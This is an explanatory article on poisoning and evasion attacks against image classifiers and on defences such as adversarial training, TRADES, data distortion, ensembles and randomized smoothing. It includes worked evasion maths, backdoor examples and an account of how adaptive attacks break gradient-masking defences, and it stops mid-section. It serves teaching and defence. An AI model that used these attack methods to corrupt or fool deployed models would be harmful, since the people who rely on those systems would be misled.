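# Federated learning, adversarial training, data distortion and model ensembles as defences against poisoning and evasion

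## What are poisoning and evasion, and what can developers do about them while building a model?

Poisoning and evasion are the two main ways to deliberately make a machine-learning model give wrong answers. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, or the updates that go into training, so that the finished model misbehaves. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input without changing the model. For example, a few black and white stickers on a road sign can make a classifier mistake it for a different sign. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies both attacks, predates the current generation of AI but has found no general defence against either. Researchers were fooling spam filters with altered emails by 2004 and poisoning a detector of computer worms by 2006.

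Most of the vocabulary here comes from two public documents that describe the attacks and the countermeasures. The first is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes it as a voluntary reference. The second is the AI Exchange, a website from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its guidance on web security. According to the website's *0. AI Security Overview*, it has more than 300 pages by over 170 authors, and its contributors have supplied 70 pages to each of two standards: a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act and an international standard on AI security.

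### How a classifier learns, and where the attacks come in

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set. Its parameters are the numbers, sometimes billions of them, that determine how an input turns into a score for each label. Training sets these parameters. The developer supplies labelled examples and chooses a loss, a number that gets larger the more the classifier's scores disagree with the correct labels. For each parameter, the training program calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

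A poisoner changes the training examples so that lowering the loss moves the parameters where the poisoner wants them. Someone attempting evasion can instead hold the parameters fixed, use the same calculus to compute how the loss responds to each pixel, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

Poisoning comes early in the sequence of collecting data, training a model and using it. The OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* describes how an attacker may change the data at the supplier, on its way to the developer, or in the developer's storage. Evasion comes last, once the model is answering queries. If a model keeps learning from users' input after release, poisoning can also happen then. For example, fake accounts can poison a system that recommends products by posting glowing reviews.

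In most documented real-world cases of poisoning, the system was still learning from data that outsiders sent in. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and the company took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues describe a third case, in which somebody submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to the virus-sharing service VirusTotal so that its classifier would mislabel the whole family.

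### Untargeted, clean-label and backdoor poisoning

Untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning and OWASP calls sabotage, is meant to lower a model's accuracy across ordinary inputs. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter with junk emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails learned to associate everyday words with spam and blocked real messages. Such damage is hard to hide because it shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already monitor.

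In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, and the model works normally the rest of the time. Gu and colleagues built the first backdoor in 2017 by pasting a small patch onto some training images and changing their labels to a chosen class. Adding the patch to an image was then enough to make the model assign it to that class. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of an attacker who adds pictures of houses, labelled as fighter planes, to the training set of a missile's camera. A decent test set would expose this. But if only houses with a white cross on the door carry the false label, ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor, because no test picture shows such a house. The attacker must then paint crosses on real doors, so a backdoor requires access both during training and after deployment. According to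 Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires both.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters samples slightly, but their labels still look correct. This method is useful against malware classifiers because outsiders can submit program files to a threat-intelligence platform but can't choose the labels, which come from antivirus signatures. For example, an attacker could submit harmless programs that share an unusual feature. The platform would correctly label them harmless, and a classifier trained on them may learn to associate the feature with harmless files. The attacker could then add the feature to real malware to help it evade detection. Severi and colleagues built clean-label attacks with small triggers against classifiers for Windows, PDF and Android files. Such attacks usually need more poisoned samples than those with false labels, but checking the labels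 won't reveal them.

As the malware case shows, these categories overlap. An attack can be both "clean-label", which describes its means, and "backdoor", which describes its result. NIST reserves "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change the answer on a few chosen inputs without any trigger, while OWASP uses the phrase for backdoors.

### An evasion attack worked out by hand

The simplest classifier is a linear one, and it is enough to show why evasion works. Let the input be a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel: 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model multiplies every number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

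s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

A positive score s means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

The attacker has a picture of a cat and may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so this is a shift of eight levels, which is hard to see. Changing a single value moves the score by 0.01 × 0.031, roughly 0.0003, which is next to nothing. But the attacker can pick the direction of every change. If he lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, all 3,072 tiny effects point the same way, and the score falls by

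3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Any cat picture that scored below 0.96 is now a "dog". (The sum ignores pixels already at full black or full brightness, which have no room to move.)

Random noise of the same strength moves each value up or down by 8/255 with equal probability. Most of the effects cancel, so the typical shift in the score is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the shift from a calculated change. A model can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail against a calculated change no larger than the grain. With weights of the same magnitude, a picture with ten times as many values gives the attacker ten times the shift, though no single value changes by more than before.

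For neural networks, the best-known version of this trick is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* gives the formula:

p = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

Here J is the loss for a picture x with correct label l and parameters θ, ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the picture, ε is the most each value in the picture may change, and p is the change to add. With a linear classifier and a standard loss, the formula gives exactly the attack above. A neural network is not linear, and its gradient changes as the picture does, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

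Criminals seldom use computed attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose case study appears in the NIST taxonomy, examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Between July and December 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, using methods such as masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. Most published evidence on defences concerns computed attacks, so it is a better guide to the worst case than to typical fraud.

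### Threat models and measures

A claim that a defence "works" means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything including the parameters, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. Intermediate cases are called grey-box. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make to find out how a system fares against the worst adversary. Keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target, where they often work too.

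In evasion, the attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. It is commonly measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The cat picture above changed by 8/255 in L-infinity and by about 1.74 in L2. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could change a single colour value and shift the score by 0.005, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values and shift the score by 0.28. A robustness figure therefore has to come with both a norm and a size, and figures for different norms are not comparable. Neither norm describes a sticker on a road sign very well, since a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. In poisoning, the budget is normally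 the share of training samples, or of participants in the training, that the attacker controls.

Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget. If a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, but only 5,000 after an attacker has altered all of them, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the output the attacker chose. It is the natural measure for backdoors, because a backdoored model can have excellent clean accuracy. For untargeted poisoning, the drop in clean accuracy measures the damage.

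Robust accuracy holds only for the attack used to measure it, and a better attack may lower it. Researchers therefore insist on testing with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a defence rounds off pixel values, so that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An off-the-shelf attack that follows the gradient will stall, making the defence look strong, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can substitute an approximate gradient and continue. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen published defences by tailoring an attack to each. A real attacker may not know the defence, but it is unwise to rely on that, since the results of a test that assumes ignorance may not hold if the attacker learns how the defence works.

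### Four defences

Developers can take four measures while building a model. Federated learning trains one shared model from updates that many clients compute on their own data without sharing it. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Data distortion adds noise to data, or smooths, compresses or mixes it, to destroy whatever an attacker put there. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by vote or average.

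| Defence | Against poisoning | Against evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Spreads the data over many holders, but also lets in untrusted ones | Not designed for it |
| Adversarial training | Secondary use, against poison made of slight alterations | Main purpose |
| Data distortion | Meant to break triggers in the training data | Related methods add noise in training or distort inputs during use |
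| Ensemble | Meant to contain the damage if poison reaches some of the models | Sometimes used, on the theory that one input will not fool every model |

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends all four defences, listing them in its overview among thirteen measures under the heading "Have resilient models". Its detailed entries are much more cautious than the list. The entry on federated learning deals mainly with preventing data leaks, and warns that a large network of clients gives poisoners more ways in. Ensembles become less effective as the amount of poisoned data grows, and adversarial training may not work against new methods of attack. The overview also cautions that many of its measures are expensive, and that those which alter the learning process or the data can have unintended side effects on the model's normal work.

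NIST's taxonomy is organised by attack and discusses each mitigation together with its limits. Against evasion, Vassilev and colleagues single out three approaches that have held up: adversarial training; randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction over many noisy copies of an input; and formal verification, a mathematical check of the network that does not yet scale to large models. Against poisoning they discuss, among other things, ensembles that vote and schemes that train each model on a separate slice of the data. They treat federated learning mainly as a setting in which poisoning happens. The two documents agree on this point more closely than the OWASP list suggests, and federated learning seems not to belong with the other three defences.

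### What NIST concludes about trade-offs

Vassilev and colleagues think developers have to make trade-offs among accuracy, robustness and fairness. Systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust and less fair, while systems optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing both tend to reduce accuracy on clean data, and adversarial training is also slow because the developer has to generate new attacks throughout. Widely used learning algorithms also lack the kind of security proof that supports some of modern cryptography. Developers have adopted most mitigations because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack can defeat them.

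Vassilev and colleagues conclude in their taxonomy that in most cases no compromise is mathematically best, but a developer can still discard bad ones. Suppose model A has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, B has 85% and 50%, and C has 84% and 45%. Nobody should pick C on these figures, because B is better on both measures. Neither A nor B is better than the other on both, so they lie on what economists call the Pareto front, the set of options that one can improve in one respect only by giving something up in another. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to plot new defences this way, with every attribute measured together, and they leave the choice along the front to the organisation that will use the model. A would be a reasonable choice for an app that sorts holiday photos, but probably not for a face-recognition gate that fraudsters probe every day.

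## How does adversarial training resist evasion, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training is the usual way to get from a model like A in that example to one like B. The developer attacks the model throughout training and updates its parameters on the attacked inputs, with their correct labels. Most current versions are based on the method of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8% under a strong attack with ε = 8/255. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, but such networks usually get almost nothing right under attack.

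### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on average. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small after an attacker has done his worst within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over p of J(θ, x + p, l) ], with every entry of p between −ε and +ε

As before, J is the loss on a picture x with correct label l, θ is the model's parameters, and p is the change that the attacker adds. The attacker chooses p to maximise the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimise that maximum. If training brought this maximum loss close to zero, no allowed change could fool the model on those pictures. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large neural network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to the two.

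The rough solution to the inner half is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With Mądry and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, where ε is eight of the 255 brightness levels, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random change p, with every entry between −8 and +8 levels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, move every colour value two levels in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any change that now exceeds eight levels. Do this seven times.
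3. Compute the gradient with respect to the parameters at the altered picture, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss there.

Written as a formula, each round of the second stage is

p ← clip(p + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x + p, l)), −ε, +ε)

where α is the step size. The clipping is the "projection" in the method's name. Suppose one colour value starts at +3 and the gradient there is positive. The first three rounds take it to +5, then +7, then +8, since +9 would break the budget. By then all the other values in the picture have moved too, which may have reversed the sign of the gradient here. If so, the fourth round brings the value back down to +6. A one-step attack that started from the unaltered picture would have sent it straight to +8 and left it there.

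The third stage needs justification, because changing the parameters may make a different attack the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions, moving the parameters against the gradient computed at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

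The method also depends on PGD finding attacks that are close to the worst possible. To check this, the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. It ended up in many different places, but the losses were similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That has held up fairly well, though later attacks raise the error rate by a few percentage points.

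Network size also matters, because a decision boundary that stays clear of a whole box around every picture has to be more intricate than one that only separates the pictures. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks put every picture in the same class, although ordinary training worked on them.

The 45.8% assumes an attacker who has the model's parameters. When the attacks came from an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, and when they came from a copy with ordinary training it was 86.0%. (Ensemble adversarial training, which borrows its attacks from other models, aims at this weaker kind of attacker.)

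Adversarial training is slow because each round of PGD needs its own gradient computation. Training with seven rounds needs eight gradient computations per step, compared with one in ordinary training, and the ten rounds now common bring that to eleven. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the actual increase in computing at nine times, presumably because computing a gradient with respect to the picture skips some of the work needed for a gradient with respect to the parameters.

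### Cheaper attacks, and a dial for the trade-off

An obvious way to reduce the computation is to replace the seven rounds with one, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), so that each training step needs only two gradient computations. Mądry and colleagues tried this and found that at larger perturbation budgets the network learned to resist only FGSM's attacks and had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got it to work by starting each attack from a random point in the allowed region, as PGD does. They also borrowed speed-ups from competitions in fast ordinary training, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and applied them to rival methods too. These included "free" adversarial training, which replays each batch of pictures several times and uses one gradient computation per replay to update both the attack and the parameters.

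| Training method (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Gradient computations per step | Training time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 2 | 12 minutes | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| "Free", eight replays | 1 | 21 minutes | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| PGD, seven rounds | 8 | 69 minutes | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The times also reflect how many passes over the data each method needed. FGSM training scored more than four points below PGD training in Wong and colleagues' results, although they describe it as just as effective. It was still much faster than Mądry and colleagues' original code, which took about 83 hours on the same hardware. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, FGSM training took 12 hours and gave 43% robust accuracy at the small budget of 2/255.

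TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changes the objective instead. It rests on a simple identity. A model fails on an attacked picture either because it was already wrong about the original, or because it was right and the picture lay within ε of the decision boundary. So

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

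Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.30% clean accuracy and, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 47.04% robust accuracy. Its robust error of 52.96% was therefore 12.70% natural error plus 40.26% boundary error. About three quarters of its errors under attack came from the boundary. TRADES gives each part its own term:

min over θ of the average of [ J(θ, x, l) + β · max over p of D(f(x), f(x + p)) ]

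Here f(x) is the model's output, D measures how much two outputs differ, and β sets the weight of the second term (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the answer was right. The attack has to start slightly away from the original picture, because at the original the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

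β works as a dial. On a mid-sized network, β = 0.1 gave 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy, β = 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%, and β = 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% and 56.61%. Compared with Mądry and colleagues' network, that is 2.4 points more natural error and 12 points less boundary error. An entry based on the method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions.

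### Two ways in which training fails

During one-step training, a reasonably robust network can drop to 0% accuracy against PGD within a couple of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), even on the pictures it is training on. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It is easy to miss because the network still handles FGSM examples well and its clean accuracy stays high, and these are the figures a developer would normally log. One of their runs ended at 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. They recommend running a five-round PGD attack on a single batch of training pictures at the end of each epoch, which takes little compute, and stopping with the earlier version of the network if accuracy has suddenly dropped. In that run, stopping in time preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, though clean accuracy was then only 71.14%.

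Researchers disagree about the cause. Wong and colleagues suspected a lack of variety, because FGSM from a fixed start changes almost every colour value by exactly ε and the network learns to resist only those extreme changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps by making the average change shorter, not by adding variety, since over a shorter distance the loss is closer to the straight line that FGSM assumes.

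A random start fails at larger perturbation budgets, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 it only delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later remedies. GradAlign keeps the gradients at clean and attacked pictures similar, other methods learn a good starting point or reuse attacks from earlier epochs, and N-FGSM drops the projection and makes the changes to the pictures stronger. N-FGSM's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter changes are what helps, and the 2024 paper concludes that none of these methods properly explains the collapse.

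Robust overfitting is slower and affects PGD training and TRADES as well. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for longer, which rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, hurts a great deal in adversarial training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust error, the share of attacked pictures that the network gets wrong. At epoch 100 they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Robust error on test pictures fell to 43.2% just afterwards, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training pictures kept falling throughout, so a developer who logs only that loss will not see the model getting worse. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, robust error rose from 62.7% at its best to 85.5% at the end.

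Gentler learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not prevent this. Of the standard remedies for overfitting, only adding unlabelled data ever did better than stopping training early, and it did so only at some epochs, with erratic results. The developer should therefore attack a held-out set of pictures at regular intervals during training and keep the version of the network that does best on it.

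The discovery also removed most of TRADES's apparent advantage over plain PGD training. TRADES's published robust error of 43.4% came from a network saved early in training, and when Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error reached 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped early, got 43.2%, so TRADES had no lead by this measure. Other refinements of the time did no better. Both early-stopped figures are slightly too low because the test set was used to choose when to stop. TRADES still has a setting for balancing accuracy on clean inputs against robustness, which is a good reason to use it.

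### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy can vary greatly with the attack used to measure it. Zhang and colleagues measured one of their TRADES models at 49% under PGD and 84% under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, so testing with only the second would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, tests a model's robustness with four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and one uses the model's output scores instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that lists each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture and any extra training data.

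AutoAttack is a stricter test than PGD, and the difference can affect how models rank. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results under both for a group of ImageNet models from RobustBench. Eleven of them score two to six points lower under AutoAttack, which is enough to change the order of some models. The gap can be wider for new methods. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues add a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by nine and a half points under 20-round PGD (from 49.12% to 58.66%), but by three points under AutoAttack (from 44.28% to 47.28%). AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a defence with unusual parts still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack built for it.

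### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench does not list what each network would have scored with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplied these scores in July 2026 for all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, in four tracks. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched architecture | Most robust model: clean / robust |
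|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | 78.80% / 62.12% |

The accuracy gap is smallest where the attack is weakest and largest on CIFAR-100, where similar-looking classes have less room between them. These gaps are estimates, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and code repositories, and part of any gap may come from differences in how the models were trained. For about half the models, nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a close relative. With exact matches only, the mean gap ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The CIFAR-100 gap shrinks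 most, from 17.5 to 14.0, but only ten models there have an exact match.

The averages also include models from as far back as 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 model shows what the best work achieves, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. The robust model misclassifies 6.4% of these pictures and the ordinary classifier 0.5%, so a user who never meets an attacker sees about thirteen times as many errors with the robust model.

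That record is not very recent. Bunzel points out that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The ImageNet comparison of November 2026 still uses leaderboard models from 2020 to 2024. Gonçalves and colleagues' work is newer, but they use much smaller networks, so their 47% falls well short of 75.28%.

### Can the trade-off be reduced?

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and robustness with an artificial example. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the strips is never wrong on clean inputs, but an attacker can push any input into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked.

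The conflict arises because inputs with opposite labels lie within ε of each other. Photographs of cats and dogs are mostly further apart than that, and people can easily recognise a picture whose colours have shifted by eight levels at random. So a classifier that is both accurate and robust may well exist. The gap that Bunzel measured may come from too little data, too small a network or poor training, in which case it should shrink as those improve.

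Bartoldson and colleagues trained a very large network on 500 million images, mostly made by an image generator, and reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% on attacked ones. Both figures are far above those of 2017. Extra training images don't need human labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels the extra images and the robust model is trained to reproduce those labels on both the clean and the attacked versions.

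Clean and robust accuracy can also both improve without new data. In Gonçalves and colleagues' comparison, RiFT, a 2023 method, raised a small PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 85.04% to 85.57% and its robust accuracy from 44.28% to 46.21%, so plain PGD training was not on the Pareto front. Their own module gained more robustness but lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy.

Bunzel replies to such claims that progress is real but the gap remains. The largest lead any robust model had over its matched ordinary model was 0.4 points, and robust models were well behind on average in every track. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks, the robust model closest to the best ordinary classifier was 4.27 points behind it, and that model is a hybrid of a robust classifier and a non-robust one. Extra data and larger networks also help ordinary training, so rising clean accuracy in robust models does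 not by itself show a smaller trade-off. It seems that the trade-off is not fixed, but that nobody has yet found a training method that reliably avoids it.

### Would more data and larger models be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. With perfect synthetic data their formula reduces to

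loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, and the formula recommends growing both at about the same rate. E remains however large they get. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

According to the laws, the previous record-holder was too large for its data, and a network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point. Further improvement soon requires far more computation. The 73.71% model and its close relatives needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and getting to 90% would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. The details of an extrapolation over eight or nine orders of magnitude deserve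 little trust, and a better architecture or algorithm would change the curve. Still, scaling up the present method is unlikely to solve the problem, even for tiny pictures in ten classes. Some researchers have drawn gloomy conclusions for large language models.

Attacked pictures that people also misclassify can explain the plateau at 90%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the best network, and failed on many of them. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer showed what their labels said. In some, the object was too blurred to recognise. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people classified all the other test pictures correctly, their average score would be 90.46%, almost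 exactly where the scaling law levels off.

Three colleagues are a small sample, and the near-perfect agreement between the two numbers may be partly luck. Still, 100% can't be the target on a benchmark where calling a dog-like picture a dog counts as an error. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The network is still well behind people, but by less than it appears on the leaderboard.

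*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) finds similar diminishing returns for one family of networks with certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no attack within the budget can change the answer. Each doubling of the data helped less than the last, and adding data without enlarging the model eventually brought no further improvement. Randomized smoothing was an exception, as its estimated performance kept improving well with more data.

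### Attacks outside the trained budget

Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes covered by the inner maximum and gives no guarantee against others. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, which let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network classified 89.3% of test pictures correctly under their strongest attack, but its accuracy fell sharply just past 0.3. Training with a larger ε helps only partly, because it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures and because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey.

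Attackers can also exceed the norm bound, as with stickers on a road sign. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes many pixel values by large amounts, yet people hardly notice. Such rotations and small shifts in position fool leading image classifiers. Changing an image's hue and saturation but not its brightness can also cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, according to earlier work reviewed in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025).

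Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models against changes of any size that left the object recognisable to people. They laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over pictures, pasted in other objects, and used artistic renderings and ordinary corruptions such as blur. Most of the models had no adversarial training, so the results show the effect of scale alone. Ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2 points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13.4. The larger models also tended to have more data, so size probably explains part of the first figure. Careful selection of data seemed to matter more than volume. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many pictures.

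They then ran a small test of whether adversarial training carries over to unseen attacks. They trained three copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, for three more epochs each, with a geometric pattern on half of the pictures. The networks became much better at classifying pictures covered by patterns, including patterns with new shapes, but the protection did not carry over to patterns in new colours. Six people who took a ten-class version of the test stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest pattern.

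A developer can include rotations, colour shifts or several norms at once in the inner maximum, and Rice and colleagues cite work that does so. But OWASP warns that adversarial training may not work against new methods of attack. In practice, this means the developer has to choose each kind of perturbation before training starts.

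## Can noise and input transformations stop evasion?

A developer can try to remove an alteration from a picture before the model classifies it, instead of training the model to withstand altered inputs. This does not require guessing the attack in advance, and the cleaning step can be added to an existing model. Simple versions, such as compressing the picture, stop some attackers who don't know about them but very few who do. Adding random noise to many copies of the picture and using the model's most common answer works better, because sufficiently small changes provably cannot alter the result.

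### Why distortion might work

An adversarial change is made of many small adjustments that have to line up with the model's weights, whereas the cat in a photograph survives quite rough handling. A transformation that throws away fine detail might therefore destroy the attack and leave the cat. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five such transformations on ImageNet:

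- Cropping and rescaling shifts the adversarial change to a different position and size.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of eight levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Total variance minimization drops a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest picture that fits the rest.
- Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches of clean photographs, so that no pixel the attacker touched remains.

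A network trained on ordinary photographs does worse on distorted ones even without an attack, so Guo and colleagues retrained their network on pictures transformed in the same way. With the ordinary network, quilting and total variance minimization gave 30–40% accuracy under attack. With a retrained network, quilting defeated 80–90% of attacks computed against the ordinary one. When the attacker computed attacks against the retrained networks themselves, the better defences still classified up to half of the pictures correctly, but JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did poorly. Even with retraining, the three better defences were less accurate on clean pictures, at 65–70% compared with 76% for the ordinary network.

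In all these tests, the attacker did not know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues expected that knowing about it would not help the attacker much, because their two preferred methods, quilting and total variance minimization, were random and hard to differentiate through.

### Gradient masking

The linear cat classifier shows what is wrong with relying on a missing gradient. Suppose the developer rounds every colour value to one of eight levels, which are 1/7 apart. A change of 8/255 now leaves most values exactly where they were after rounding. But if the values are evenly spread, about 22% of them (675 of 3,072) lie close enough to a threshold for the attacker to push them over it in the direction he wants, and each of those moves by a full 1/7. The score falls by

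675 × 0.01 × 1/7 ≈ 0.96,

which is what the attack achieved without the defence. Yet the rounding leaves a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Researchers call this gradient masking: the defence hides the gradient, but the adversarial examples are still there.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can obscure the gradients an attacker uses. It can include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can act at random, so that the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Or it can run the picture through a chain of computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

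Their workaround for steps like rounding is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the real transformation g and the classifier f, but computes the gradient as if g were some smooth function that resembles it. JPEG compression returns nearly the same picture it received, so the attacker can simply pretend that it does nothing:

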